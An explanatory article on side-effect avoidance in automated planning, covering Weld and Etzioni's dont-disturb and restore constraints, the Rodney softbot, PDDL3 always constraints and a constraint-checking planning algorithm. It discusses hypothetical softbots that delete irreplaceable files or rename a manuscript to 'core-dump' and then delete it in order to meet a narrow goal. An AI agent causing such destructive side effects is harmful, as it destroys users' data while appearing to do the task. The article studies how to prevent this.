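# Avoiding Side Effects in Planning: From Constraints Against New Violations to Impact Penalties

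## Planners, software robots and the damage a correct plan can do

A plan can correctly achieve its goal and still ruin things outside that goal. Side-effect avoidance is the problem of preventing this damage. Artificial intelligence researchers took it up in the early 1990s, in work on automated planning, which concerns programs that work out which actions to take and in what order. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington proposed giving these programs background constraints, which are conditions they may not break whatever their task. Later researchers tried penalizing programs for changing the world too much. The problem is now a practical one for language-model agents that work on people's files.

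### A goal and everything outside it

A planner is a program that takes descriptions of the initial state (the facts that hold when it receives its task), the goal, and the available actions. It returns a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

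Imagine a disk that is more than 90% full and holds two large files. One is `paper.tex`, a manuscript in LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists write in. The other is `results.dat`, a file of measurements. The initial state consists of four facts: `paper.tex` is a file, `results.dat` is a file, `results.dat` has a copy on tape, and disk use is above 90%. Planners of the classical kind treat every fact missing from the list as false, so `paper.tex` has no copy on tape. Three actions are available:

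- `rm` deletes a file. Its precondition is that the file exists. Its effects are that the file no longer exists and that disk use drops below 90%.
- `archive` copies a file to tape. Its precondition is that the file exists, and its effect is that a tape copy exists.
- `compress` shrinks a file. Its precondition is that the file exists. Its effects are that the file is in compressed form and that disk use drops below 90%.

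The goal is a single fact, disk use below 90%. Deleting or compressing either file frees enough space to reach it. Here are four plans that achieve the goal.

| Plan | What else changes |
|---|---|
| `rm results.dat` | The data leave the disk; the tape copy remains |
| `rm paper.tex` | The manuscript is gone for good |
| `archive paper.tex`, then `rm paper.tex` | The manuscript leaves the disk; a tape copy now exists |
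| `compress paper.tex` | Someone has to uncompress the manuscript before working on it |

The planner treats deleting the manuscript and deleting the data that are safe on tape as equally good, because each takes one step and has the same effect on disk use. The goal specifies one fact about the final state and leaves every other fact free to change. Worse, many planners would never generate the archive-then-delete plan. A planner that works backwards from the goal adds an action only when one of its effects supplies something still missing, and neither the goal nor `rm` requires a tape copy.

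Planners of the early 1990s did protect some facts. If one step would undo a condition that another step relied on, the planner detected the clash and reordered the steps or tried something else. If the user also asks for a printout of `paper.tex`, the planner will print the file before deleting it, because printing requires it. Once the file is printed, the planner is again free to delete it.

A side effect is a change the agent causes that is not part of its goal. All four plans in the table have side effects, but most people would mind only one of the plans. A rule against all side effects would therefore leave the planner with no plan it could use. The three descriptions don't specify which changes matter, so somebody has to supply that information.

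Planning researchers call a planner sound if every plan it returns is guaranteed to achieve its goal, given certain explicit assumptions. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, pointed out that soundness doesn't prevent harm, since many plans may achieve the same goal with different side effects. They saw the greatest danger in the program's ability to plan. Classical planning assumes that the agent knows the initial state completely, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects, so a planner that deletes the manuscript under those assumptions has correctly computed that the manuscript will be gone. As late as 2022, the position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* still described side effects of plans for underspecified goals as a less studied risk than the familiar one of a plan failing in execution.

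### Rodney

This became a practical worry with planners that acted on real computer systems. Etzioni's group at the University of Washington built softbots, or software robots, which are programs that pursue a user's goals by issuing commands to a computer system and reading the output. *Building Softbots for UNIX*, a report that Etzioni, Lesh and Segal began to circulate in November 1992, described the group's first complete softbot, Rodney, which operated UNIX. Rodney's effectors, the means by which it changed things, were commands such as `mv`, which moves or renames a file, and `compress`. Its sensors were commands such as `ls`, which lists the contents of a directory, and `pwd`, which shows the user's current directory. The group had encoded more than forty UNIX commands as actions with preconditions and effects.

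The user gave Rodney a goal, and the program chose the commands. It carried out three broad kinds of task. It monitored for events, such as posts on the market bulletin board containing the word "bicycle", which it displayed at once. It maintained standing constraints, such as keeping every file in a shared directory readable by the group. It also found things and acted on them, for example by compressing at midnight all files over 10 megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week. Mail filtering and intrusion detection were desired features that did not yet work.

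Nobody could give Rodney a complete initial state, because no program knows every file on every machine it can reach, and other users keep changing things. So Rodney alternated between planning and acting. It would run an `ls` partway through making a plan, add what it learned to its model of the system, and continue planning. If a command failed, it went back to its most recent choice and tried an alternative. Rodney's designers conceded that executing steps during planning undermined the formal guarantees, including soundness, of the algorithm they had started from.

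A successor, the Internet Softbot, could also use file transfer, printing and mail. According to *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995), it had handled requests to watch disk use and notify the user, to keep an archive directory compressed, and to find a person's e-mail address from their name. It was a prototype that rarely ran for more than a few days before it needed rebooting, but it worked on actual files.

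### The file named core-dump

A planner can do damage when its task involves gathering information. Suppose a user wants to delete a file named `core-dump` (UNIX saves the memory of a crashed program in such files, which take up a lot of room). Rodney has to find the file before deleting it. But for a planner, "some file has the name core-dump" is a condition to make true, and renaming a file is one way to do that. Rodney could therefore rename `paper.tex` to `core-dump` and then delete the manuscript.

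Etzioni and his co-authors wrote that Rodney may do this if nothing in its goal language prevents it. They did not report that it had. But Rodney was a working system, with the renaming command and a planner that would accept the shortcut. Their general diagnosis was that when a description is meant to pick out a particular object, it is a mistake to change the world so that another object fits it. The program should search without changing the relevant properties and stop when it finds the object.

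Their remedy was in the goal language, UWL, which Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues (1992), in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information*, had introduced. UWL adds a third truth value, "unknown", to true and false. It also separates the effects of an action into those that change the world and those that only change what the planner knows. Renaming a file is an effect of the world-changing sort, whereas `wc`, the command that counts the words in a file, only yields information. Every subgoal then carries one of three labels:

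- `satisfy` lets the planner reach the condition by any means, by changing the world or by observing it.
- `find-out` asks the planner, roughly, to determine that a condition is true without changing it in the process. Rodney typically does this by using only actions that observe.
- `hands-off` requires the plan to do nothing that changes the condition.

With `find-out` on "some file has the name core-dump", renaming the manuscript no longer counts as an answer.

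`find-out` protects only the condition it is attached to, though. In the group's own encoding of `wc`, the file's existence and name are marked `find-out`, but its readability is marked `satisfy`, so Rodney may change a file's access permissions in order to count its words. The user may well want that, but it is a side effect of a request that sounds purely informational, and whoever wrote the encoding accepted it when choosing the annotation for that precondition.

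`hands-off` comes closer to a general safeguard. In the paper's example, putting `hands-off` on the condition that something is a file keeps Rodney from deleting any files. On the full disk above, this rule excludes every plan that uses `rm` and leaves only compression. That protects the manuscript, but it also blocks the deletion of `results.dat`, which would have done the user no harm, and it would leave Rodney with no plan if every file were already compressed. Users sometimes want softbots to delete files. A better rule would distinguish files with backups from files without them, and it would apply to every task, so that nobody had to write it into each new goal.

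### The 1994 scenarios

Weld and Etzioni (1994) looked for that better rule in *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)*, which opens with two scenarios. In one, a construction robot ordered to fill a pothole does so, but leaves its steam roller, lumps of tar and a patch of spilled oil on a busy road. In the other, a softbot ordered to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files without first copying them to tape.

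Both stories are hypothetical. The Internet Softbot did monitor disk use, but when Etzioni and Weld retold the disk story in their other 1994 article, they described it as something that would make users prefer less powerful tools if it happened. They also acknowledged there that their ideas for softbot safety were preliminary and not yet implemented. The evidence for the danger in 1994 was therefore an argument about what planners are free to do, with no recorded accidents to support it.

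Nobody can bring back the LaTeX files, but a crew can tow the steam roller away. The robot presumably had to have the roller on the road while it worked, so a ban on ever obstructing the highway would rule out the repair. Its mistake was failing to clear up afterwards. Weld and Etzioni therefore defined one constraint, `dont-disturb`, for things an agent must never break, and a weaker one, `restore`, for things it must put back by the end if it can.

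Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov, whose 1942 story "Runaround" sets out three laws for robots. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders except where they conflict with the First. Weld and Etzioni kept this ranking of avoiding harm above obedience, but applied it to losses far milder than injury, so a softbot that can free disk space only by destroying valuable files should refuse the order. They offered their constraints to illustrate the technical problems that Asimov's law raises, and did not claim to have found the right way to formalize it.

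### Earlier work on unstated interests

Weld and Etzioni credited several people with seeing parts of the problem earlier. They traced `dont-disturb` to Robert Wilensky and, more extensively, to his student Marc Luria, under the heading of "goal conflict". The two had worked at Berkeley on the UNIX Consultant, a program that answered beginners' questions about UNIX in English. Wilensky, Chin and colleagues reported in *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project* (1988) that when a user asked how to free up disk space, the program answered, "Use rm. However, any file that is removed cannot be recovered." This was the same problem as the LaTeX case, six years earlier, but the program's answer included a warning.

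The warning came from the program's planning component, which Luria built. It used what he called interests, general states of affairs that the program assumes a user cares about, such as having access to one's files or keeping the system load low. Luria (1987), in *Expressing Concern*, distinguished these from goals. Preserving the contents of one's files is an interest, while preserving the contents of `file1` is a goal, which the program infers only when a plan threatens it. An interest is very nearly a background condition, something the user wants left intact whatever the current task. The goal about `file1` is a ground instance of that condition, meaning the condition applied to one named file.

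Luria thought it hopeless to check every effect of a plan against every possible wish of the user. Instead, a human expert on UNIX marked the effects of each plan that were most likely to cause trouble, and stored them with the plan as "concerns", each with a degree. The program ignored concerns of low degree, warned the user about those of moderate degree, and changed the plan or looked for another when the degree was high. When a user asked how to rename a file from `paul` to `mary`, for instance, it gave the command and added that an existing file called `mary` would be lost. Wilensky and colleagues noted that a warning about lost files would probably be out of place if the user had asked to delete a file, since the loss is then intended.

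The scheme depended on what the expert had thought to write down. Wilensky and colleagues called the program's stock of concerns fragmentary and admitted that it might warn about one question but not about another with the same structure. These gaps were tolerable because the Consultant could only give advice, and a person read the warning and decided whether to type `rm`. Rodney typed the command itself, so nobody would see a moderate concern before the command ran unless the program stopped to ask.

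The idea behind `restore` has a different source, the work of Kristian Hammond and his colleagues on agents that keep their surroundings in order. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, Hammond and Converse (1991) explored how an agent can stabilize the world to make acting in it more predictable and tractable. Weld and Etzioni found a brief mention of "clean up plans" in a longer treatment, which they cited as forthcoming and which appeared as *The stabilization of environments* (1995). Hammond's agents tidy up because an orderly world is easier to plan in, whereas a softbot with a `restore` constraint does so because the user wants things back as they were, even if the mess would never get in the softbot's way.

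Weld and Etzioni's claimed contributions were an exact meaning for both kinds of constraint, a way to build them into standard planning algorithms, and an analysis of how much computation they require.

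## Keeping a condition true versus not breaking it

Weld and Etzioni defined `dont-disturb` by comparing every state the plan passes through with the initial state. This requires less of the agent than a rule that a condition must be true.

The constraint takes a condition, which may contain variables. To stop a softbot from deleting files that have no backup, Weld and Etzioni wrote:

`dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )`

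The sign ∨ means "or", and f stands for any object. Putting a name in place of f gives a ground instance, such as "`paper.tex` is on tape, or `paper.tex` is a file". Let C be the condition, θ a choice of names for its variables, and Cθ the resulting instance. Let W₀ be the description of the initial state, and Wⱼ the description of the world after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

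> if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The sign ⊨ means that the sentence on its right follows from the description on its left. So every instance that is true when the agent receives its task must still be true after each action. This requirement does not apply to instances that are false at the start.

On the full disk described earlier, the instance for `paper.tex` is true at the start because the manuscript is a file. Deleting it straight away would make both halves of the "or" false, so the constraint forbids it. If the agent archives the manuscript first, the tape copy keeps the instance true after the deletion. The agent may delete `results.dat` at once, since a tape copy already exists, and it may compress either file. Of the four plans listed for that disk, the constraint excludes only the one that destroys the manuscript.

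Requiring every object to be a file or on tape would not work, because most objects a softbot knows about, such as printers and users, are neither. The softbot would violate the rule before it did anything. Restricting the rule to files doesn't help. "Every file is a file or is on tape" is trivially true, and it stays true after the manuscript is deleted, because the manuscript is then no longer a file. To forbid the loss, the rule has to refer back to the time when the manuscript existed.

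Some planners leave the order of steps open until something forces a choice. Weld and Etzioni required every order that such a plan permits to satisfy the constraint. A plan that contains "archive the manuscript" and "delete the manuscript" without ordering them therefore fails.

### One file that is already readable

Weld and Etzioni illustrated the difference with the condition that all files belonging to a user named Gore are read-protected, so that other people cannot open them. `dont-disturb` forbids the agent to make any protected file readable, but if Gore's `.plan` file is already readable when the agent starts, the agent need not protect it. UNIX users kept notes in `.plan` for anyone who looked them up, so an agent that protected this file would probably annoy Gore.

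In this example, Gore has two protected files, `budget.txt` and `letters.txt`, and one readable file, `.plan`. Someone might write any of the following five rules to look after them.

- An always constraint requires all three files to be protected in every state, including the initial one.
- An end-state requirement asks only that all three be protected when the plan finishes.
- `hands-off`, from the softbots' own goal language, forbids the agent to change whether a file is protected.
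- `dont-disturb` requires the files that were protected at the start to stay protected after every action.
- `restore` requires the files that were protected at the start to be protected at the end, unless the task itself demands otherwise.

The table shows which plans each rule allows, for a task that has nothing to do with file permissions.

| Plan | Always | End state | `hands-off` | `dont-disturb` | `restore` |
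|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Unprotect `budget.txt`, then protect it again | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Protect `.plan`, then unprotect it again | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Protect `.plan` for good | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

The always constraint rules out every plan for every task, however harmless, including doing nothing. This is because `.plan` is readable in the initial state, and no later action can change what was true at the start.

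The end-state requirement accepts only the plan that protects `.plan` permanently. In effect, it adds a second goal to every task, so a softbot asked to print a letter would also have to correct Gore's permissions. It also allows violations along the way, so a softbot could leave `letters.txt` open to the whole department for an hour if all three files were protected when it finished.

`hands-off` accepts only the empty plan, because the other three change somebody's permissions. `dont-disturb` is more lenient because it depends on the direction of the change. It forbids opening `budget.txt` even briefly, since someone could read the file in the meantime, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does with `.plan`. `restore` allows all four plans. A plan that unprotected `budget.txt` and left it that way would break all five rules, including `restore`.

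The protection depends on applying the definition to each file separately. If the condition were written as the complete sentence "for every f, f is protected", it would have no free variable, and its only instance would be the sentence itself. That sentence is false at the start because `.plan` is readable, and the definition places no requirement on the agent when a condition starts out false. The agent could then expose `budget.txt` and `letters.txt` too. Weld and Etzioni leave the variable free, so one readable file does not remove protection from the others.

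### Why these constraints cannot clash with one another

Weld and Etzioni contrasted their proposal with the behavioral constraints that Mark Drummond described in 1989, which require the agent to make a condition true over a particular period. Such requirements can contradict each other. If an administrator requires a shared project's files to be protected and a colleague requires them to be readable, no state of the computer satisfies both.

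Any set of `dont-disturb` constraints, by contrast, is mutually consistent, because the empty plan satisfies them all. It contains no actions, so there is no state after an action to check.

Weld and Etzioni pointed out that the consistency of ordinary standing constraints is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine it correctly in every case. Their argument is a reduction from the satisfiability problem for first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". An agent ordered to keep a first-order sentence true can obey only if the sentence is satisfiable, meaning true in some possible situation. A program that could always tell whether standing constraints can be met could therefore also tell whether any first-order sentence is satisfiable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

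The undecidability result applies to unrestricted logic. A planner with a finite list of files could in principle try every combination of facts, although the number of combinations grows exponentially. Checking whether the constraints hold in a known initial state is also straightforward. So the practical benefit of `dont-disturb` comes less from avoiding undecidability than from letting people add constraints independently. An administrator, a department and a single user can each write their own list without consulting the others, and no addition can make the combined list impossible to obey.

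`dont-disturb` constraints can still make a task impossible. If the two demands about the shared project are rewritten as `dont-disturb` constraints, one on "f is protected" and one on "f is readable", an agent can respect both by leaving every permission as it is. But if somebody then asks it to open one file to a new member of the group, it has to refuse, because these constraints rank above the user's orders. The administrator and the colleague still disagree, and their disagreement now affects the person whose request is refused.

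Weld and Etzioni also gave an example with a contradictory condition, `dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x))`, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They called it perfectly legal and said it requires the agent not to change the truth value of any instance of P. Their printed definition doesn't give this result. If P(x) means "x is protected", the instance for `budget.txt` is "`budget.txt` is protected and is not protected", which is false in every state, including the initial one. The "if" in the definition never applies, so every plan satisfies the constraint, including one that unprotects all of Gore's files.

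The behavior they described does follow from two separate constraints, `dont-disturb(P(x))` and `dont-disturb(¬P(x))`. In a completely described initial state, each file is either protected or not, so exactly one of the two constraints applies to it and keeps it that way. Together, the constraints amount to `hands-off`. The planning algorithm in the same paper also behaves as the authors intended, because it splits a condition into the parts joined by "and" and tests each action against every part.

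The mismatch also affects sensible conditions. If a user writes a single constraint on "f is protected and f is on tape", and `budget.txt` is protected but has no tape copy, the whole condition is false for `budget.txt` at the start. Under the printed definition, the agent may then unprotect the file. If each part counts separately, the file has to stay protected, which is almost certainly what the user meant. Anyone who applies the definition as printed should write one constraint for each part. Parts joined by "or" have to stay in one constraint, so that a tape copy can satisfy it when the file is deleted.

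### Things that were not there at the start

Comparing every state with the initial one also means that the agent need not preserve anything it brings about itself. This is harmless when a plan protects `.plan` and then unprotects it, but it can also allow data loss. Suppose a softbot, partway through a task, downloads a message from a mail server that keeps no copy, and saves it as `message.txt`. Later in the same plan it deletes `message.txt` to free space. At the start `message.txt` was neither a file nor on tape, so its instance of the backup condition was false, and the deletion breaks no condition that held initially. The planner protects the file only while a later step or the goal requires it.

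In many cases this is what the user would want. An agent that unpacks an archive into a temporary directory has to be able to delete the directory afterwards, and a rule protecting everything that had ever been true would fill the disk with scratch files. But `dont-disturb` also lets the agent delete the only copy of a letter if the letter was created after the reference point.

The reference point is the state of the world when the agent receives a command, so the protection depends on how the user divides the work into commands. If the user asks for the mail in one command and for disk space in the next, `message.txt` exists when the second plan begins, and the agent may not delete it without a backup. If the user asks for both in one command, the agent may delete it without one. A file can also lose protection between commands. If somebody unprotects `budget.txt` after the first command,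 the file is already readable when the second begins, and the constraint no longer covers it. Later researchers proposed other reference points, which have their own difficulties.

An agent also has to know the initial state. Weld and Etzioni assumed complete and correct information and a static world, and at the end of the paper they said that relaxing these assumptions was the most important open question. If W₀ contains only what the agent knows, the definition protects less than it appears to. A softbot that has not looked up the permissions of `letters.txt` cannot derive that the file is protected, so the constraint's "if" condition is not met and the softbot is allowed to open the file to everybody.

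*Leap Before You Look*, Golden's account of a later planner for the Internet Softbot, describes `initially`, an annotation added to the softbots' goal language. It requires the agent to know by the end of the plan whether a condition was true when it received the goal. Changing the condition cannot achieve this, because the change obscures the original value, so the agent has to look first and may change the condition afterwards. A softbot that did this for every permission it was about to change would know which files `dont-disturb` covers, but it would need extra steps to look.

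### Always constraints in PDDL3

Most later planning research adopted the stricter kind of rule. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extended PDDL, the language used to write problems for the international planning competitions, with constraints on the whole sequence of states that a plan visits. `sometime` requires a condition to hold in at least one state, `at-most-once` allows it to hold for at most one unbroken stretch, and `always` requires it to hold in every state. Gerevini and Long suggested using such constraints for safety conditions, legal requirements and operating procedures that every valid plan must respect. In one of their examples, which involves stacking blocks, a fragile block can never have anything on top of it.

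If s₀ is the initial state and a plan of n actions produces the states s₁ to sₙ, the plan satisfies `always φ` when φ holds in every state from s₀ to sₙ. For a condition without variables, the only formal difference from `dont-disturb` is that `always` requires the condition to hold in s₀, while `dont-disturb` applies only if it does. Suppose the condition is that nothing is on the fragile block, but a block is already there and the goal is to take it off. The goal is reasonable, but no plan satisfies `always` because the initial state already violates the condition.

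*On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) introduced TCORE, a program that rewrites a problem with such constraints into one without them, so that an ordinary planner can solve it. If an `always` condition is false in the initial state, TCORE returns "Unsolvable Problem" before considering any actions. Its successor LiftedTCORE, introduced in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025), makes the same check and declares the problem unsolvable because the violation is irrevocable. Given the `always` constraint on Gore's files, either program would report that no plan exists. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) covers the opposite case, a condition that must be false throughout the plan.

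For a known initial state and a finite set of objects, `dont-disturb` can nevertheless be translated into PDDL3. Go through the ground instances of the condition, and for each one that is true at the start, write an `always` constraint. For Gore the result is:

- `always`: `budget.txt` is protected
- `always`: `letters.txt` is protected

`.plan` gets no constraint. Each constraint holds in the initial state by construction, so the compiler's opening check never fails. From then on, the constraints are equivalent to `dont-disturb`. The translation has to be redone for each new initial state and can become long. With a thousand objects, a condition that relates two objects, such as "f is a copy of g", has a million instances.

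A marker fact avoids the long list. Add a fact `was-protected` to the initial state for each file that is protected there, and let no action ever change it. One constraint is then enough:

`(always (forall (?f) (imply (was-protected ?f) (protected ?f))))`

Gerevini and Long used a similar technique for another purpose. To require a condition during a given period, they introduced a dummy fact that is true only in that period and required the condition to be true whenever the dummy fact is. PDDL3 can therefore express everything `dont-disturb` can, provided someone first copies the relevant facts from the initial state.

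PDDL3 also allows soft constraints, called preferences, where a plan that breaks the condition remains valid but scores worse. The position of "for every" matters here too. In an example from Gerevini and Long, a user would like every tourist in a group to visit Paris. Written as one preference about the whole group, it counts one violation whether one tourist misses Paris or all of them do. Written as a preference for each tourist, it counts one violation per person. The same choice arises with a preference that Gore's files always be protected. A single preference for all the files is violated from the start because of `.plan`, so keeping the other two protected doesn't improve the plan's score. With one preference per file, only the preference for `.plan` is violated at the start, and exposing `budget.txt` still makes the score worse.

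### Bacchus and Kabanza, and what became of the proposal

Gerevini and Long took their interpretation of `always` from TLPlan, a planner by Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza. A TLPlan goal is a temporal logic formula about the whole sequence of states, whereas a classical goal describes only the final state. A formula with no temporal operator in front of it refers to the first state, so `dont-disturb(C)` can be written as a single formula without copying any facts: for every x, if C(x), then always C(x). This formula doesn't work in PDDL3, because its designers restricted how the operators combine so that more planners could support the language in competition, and a plain condition in a PDDL3 goal refers to the final state.

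Weld and Etzioni considered having an agent prove each action harmless in a general temporal logic. They found the idea elegant but rejected it as computationally intractable, and they judged the existing planners that handled goals about time too inefficient. Planning with such goals has since become more practical. Bonassi and colleagues tested TCORE with a standard planner on 416 problems with PDDL3-style constraints, and it solved 311 within the limit of half an hour per problem. The gain came partly from restricting the logic, which was also Weld and Etzioni's strategy.

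Ceriani and Gerevini (2015), in *Planning with Always Preferences by Compilation into STRIPS with Action Costs*, cite the 1994 paper among the early sources for `always`, along with Bacchus and Kabanza, when they explain that always preferences are useful for safety and maintenance conditions. For example, whenever a surveillance robot is outside a room, all the doors should be closed. They assume for simplicity that every preference holds in the initial state, and add in a footnote that preferences that do not are easy to handle. A building where someone has left a door open is therefore a special case in their treatment, but the 1994 definition covers it without special handling.

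The 416 problems used to test TCORE contain no such case either. Bonassi and colleagues collected plans that other planners had found for problems with preferences and turned the preferences each plan satisfied into hard constraints. A plan can satisfy an `always` preference only if the condition holds from the first state on. This method guarantees that every test problem has a solution and that no `always` condition is broken at the start.

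## How a planner checks each action against the constraints

Weld and Etzioni added a test to a standard planning algorithm so that the planner never returns a plan that violates a `dont-disturb` constraint, such as one that protects a file. The test runs each time the planner is about to add an action to a plan. If the action conflicts with a constraint, the planner can often keep it and add a step that makes it harmless.

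### How UCPOP builds a plan

They modified the algorithm of UCPOP, a planner that Scott Penberthy and Weld published in 1992. UCPOP works backwards from the goal. At each stage it picks a subgoal, which is a condition that nothing in the plan supplies yet, and looks for something that makes it true. This can be the initial state, an action already in the plan, or a new action. A new action's preconditions become further subgoals. The plan is complete when no subgoals are left. UCPOP is a partial-order planner, which means it leaves the order of steps open for as long as it can.

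Whenever UCPOP satisfies a subgoal, it records a causal link, which identifies the step that supplies the condition and the step that needs it. An action that would make a linked condition false is called a threat. UCPOP can order a threat before the step that supplies the condition or after the step that needs it. If neither order works, the planner backtracks, undoing an earlier choice and trying another. For example, suppose a planner is asked to print `paper.tex` and free up space. The initial state supplies the condition that the file exists, and the print step needs it, so `rm paper.tex` is a threat. Nothing can come before the initial state, so the planner deletes the file after printing it.

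Causal links protect only what some step of the plan needs, so the backup constraint requires a test of its own.

### The violation function

Weld and Etzioni's test compares every effect of the new action with every constraint, using a function called `violation`. The function takes an effect E and a constraint's condition C, and returns the circumstances R under which E makes C false.

The condition has to be in conjunctive normal form. This is a set of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a simple fact or its negation. The backup constraint from the 1994 paper, "f is on tape or f is a file", is a single clause with two literals. The function then works like this:

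1. Start with an empty list R.
2. Compare each literal of E with each literal of each clause in C.
3. If a literal of E is the opposite of a literal in the clause, the effect has removed one of the alternatives that could make the clause true. The clause is now false exactly when all its other literals are false, so add "all the others are false" to R.
4. Return R, with its entries joined by "or".

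To match a constraint that contains a variable with an effect on a particular object, the planner replaces the variable with the object's name. For example, when an action deletes `paper.tex`, the planner replaces the variable `f` with `paper.tex`.

| Effect of the action | Constraint | `violation` returns |
|---|---|---|
| `paper.tex` is no longer a file | f is on tape or f is a file | `paper.tex` is not on tape |
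| `paper.tex` has a tape copy | f is on tape or f is a file | false |
| `paper.tex` is in compressed form | f is on tape or f is a file | false |
| `paper.tex` is no longer a file | f is a file | true |

"False" means that the effect cannot break the constraint, so the planner adds the action without further work. "True" means that the effect always breaks it, because the clause has no other literal that could make it true. In the first row, deleting the manuscript breaks the constraint only if there is no tape copy.

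### Disavow, confront, evade, refuse

If the function returns anything other than false, the planner has to apply one of four repairs before it can go on.

- Disavow: if the effect was already true in the initial state, accept the action as it is.
- Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition S, add "S is false" as a subgoal for the moment when the action runs, so that the effect doesn't occur.
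- Evade: let the effect occur, but make sure that R is false afterwards, so that another literal keeps the clause true.
- Refuse: leave the action out and backtrack to find another way of achieving the subgoal.

Suppose the planner considers running `rm paper.tex` on the full disk. It cannot disavow the effect, because the manuscript is a file in the initial state. It cannot confront the effect either, because `rm` deletes the file under all conditions. To evade it, the planner must ensure that `paper.tex` is on tape after the deletion. It uses regression, which computes what must hold before an action for a condition to hold after it. Deleting a file from disk does not affect tapes, so the copy must exist beforehand. The planner therefore adds "`paper.tex` is on tape" as a subgoal of the `rm` step and achieves it with `archive paper.tex`. The resulting plan archives the manuscript and then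 deletes it from the disk.

If the computer has no tape drive, no action can achieve the new subgoal. The planner rejects `rm paper.tex` and tries something else, such as compressing the manuscript or deleting `results.dat`, which already has a tape copy. If every alternative fails, there is no safe plan, and the softbot has to decline the user's order.

Regression also handles a single action that does both jobs, such as a `migrate` command that moves a file from disk to tape. The function examines the deletion separately, so it returns the same R for `migrate` as for `rm`. But regressing "`paper.tex` is on tape" through `migrate` shows that the action itself guarantees the condition, so the planner can add `migrate` without a preparatory step.

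Confrontation requires an action with a conditional effect. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the language manual for that year's planning competition, includes a well-known example by Edwin Pednault. A dictionary and a briefcase are at home, and a paycheck is in the briefcase. Moving the briefcase also moves whatever is in it. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home.

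Suppose that the goal doesn't mention the paycheck, and a `dont-disturb` constraint on "the paycheck is at home" protects it instead. Moving the briefcase to the office would break the constraint, and `violation` returns true because there is no alternative literal, which rules out evasion. But the paycheck leaves home only if it is in the briefcase, so the planner adds the subgoal that the paycheck be out of the briefcase when the briefcase moves, and achieves it with an action that takes the paycheck out. The constraint would also protect the paycheck on other errands, without each goal having to mention it.

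Sometimes a planner can use either repair. For example, renaming a file with `mv` destroys any other file that already has the new name. Under the backup constraint, the planner can confront this effect by first giving the existing file a different name, so that it isn't destroyed, or evade it by copying the existing file to tape, so that the constraint still holds after `mv` destroys the original.

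### A tape copy that does not last

The disavow rule, as Weld and Etzioni printed it, lets some losses through. Suppose the tape has room for one more file. The user asks for disk use below 90% and for room on the tape when the job is done, so that tonight's backup can run. Archiving a file uses up the room. A further action, `erase`, removes one file's copy from the tape and makes room again. The planner can now produce this plan:

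1. `archive paper.tex`
2. `rm paper.tex`
3. `erase paper.tex`

The archiving step only adds a tape copy, so `violation` returns false. The deletion would break the constraint without a tape copy, but the planner evades this because the first step supplies one. The last step makes "`paper.tex` is on tape" false, and `violation` returns "`paper.tex` is not a file", which is true by then. But `paper.tex` wasn't on tape in the initial state either, so the effect of `erase` was already true at the start and, under the rule, the planner disavows it. All three steps pass, even though together they destroy the manuscript.

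The causal links don't prevent this. The link from `archive` to `rm` protects the tape copy only until `rm` has run, because no later step needs the copy. The link also forces the harmful order, since `erase` may not run between `archive` and `rm`. The definition of `dont-disturb`, however, excludes the plan, because the instance "`paper.tex` is on tape or is a file" is true at the start and false at the end.

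To repair the rule, the planner should look up the whole instance of the constraint in the initial state and disavow the effect only if that instance was false. That instance was true here because the manuscript was a file, so the planner has to find another repair for `erase paper.tex`. The effect is unconditional, and evading it would require the manuscript to be back on disk. Unless some action can copy files back from tape, the planner refuses the step. It can erase the copy of `results.dat` instead, which the constraint allows because `results.dat` is still on disk.

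With the change, no action can make an instance false if it was true at the start, so such an instance stays true in every state of the plan. The printed and corrected rules give the same answer when a clause has a single literal, such as "f is read-protected", because the effect "f is readable" was true at the start exactly if f was unprotected then. The rules differ only for clauses with an "or", like the one in the backup constraint. Weld and Etzioni's procedure for `restore` already checks the whole instance, and adds a cleanup goal only if the instance was true in the initial state.

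### What the check costs, and when it fails

Weld and Etzioni calculated that each call to `violation` takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of literals in the action's effects and c is the number of literals in the constraint. In the earlier example, `rm` has two effects and the backup constraint has two literals, so a call makes at most four comparisons. A hundred constraints of this size would need at most four hundred comparisons for each new action. The repairs are also fast. Disavowal takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, confrontation takes time proportional to the size of the condition S, and evasion takes as long as one regression. Refusal takes constant time.

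The effect on the search as a whole is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves the planner fewer options at each choice, which can speed it up. But confrontation and evasion add subgoals, and the safe plan may be much longer than the unsafe one. Weld and Etzioni warned that the planner may search much deeper or even fail to halt. A planner that can always add another step, such as compressing a file and then uncompressing it, has infinitely many unfinished plans to examine. If no safe plan exists, the softbot may keep searching and never tell its user that it refuses the order.

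The planner can also miss safe plans. A partial-order planner may decide to delete a file before it has decided which one, leaving a variable in the action. If a constraint protects `paper.tex` by name, the effect "?x is no longer a file" could match it, since ?x could turn out to be `paper.tex`. `violation` can then return an overly cautious answer, and the planner may reject the deletion even though it could have chosen `results.dat`. This flaw doesn't let unsafe plans through. Weld and Etzioni believed that removing it would make `violation` take exponential time in the worst case.

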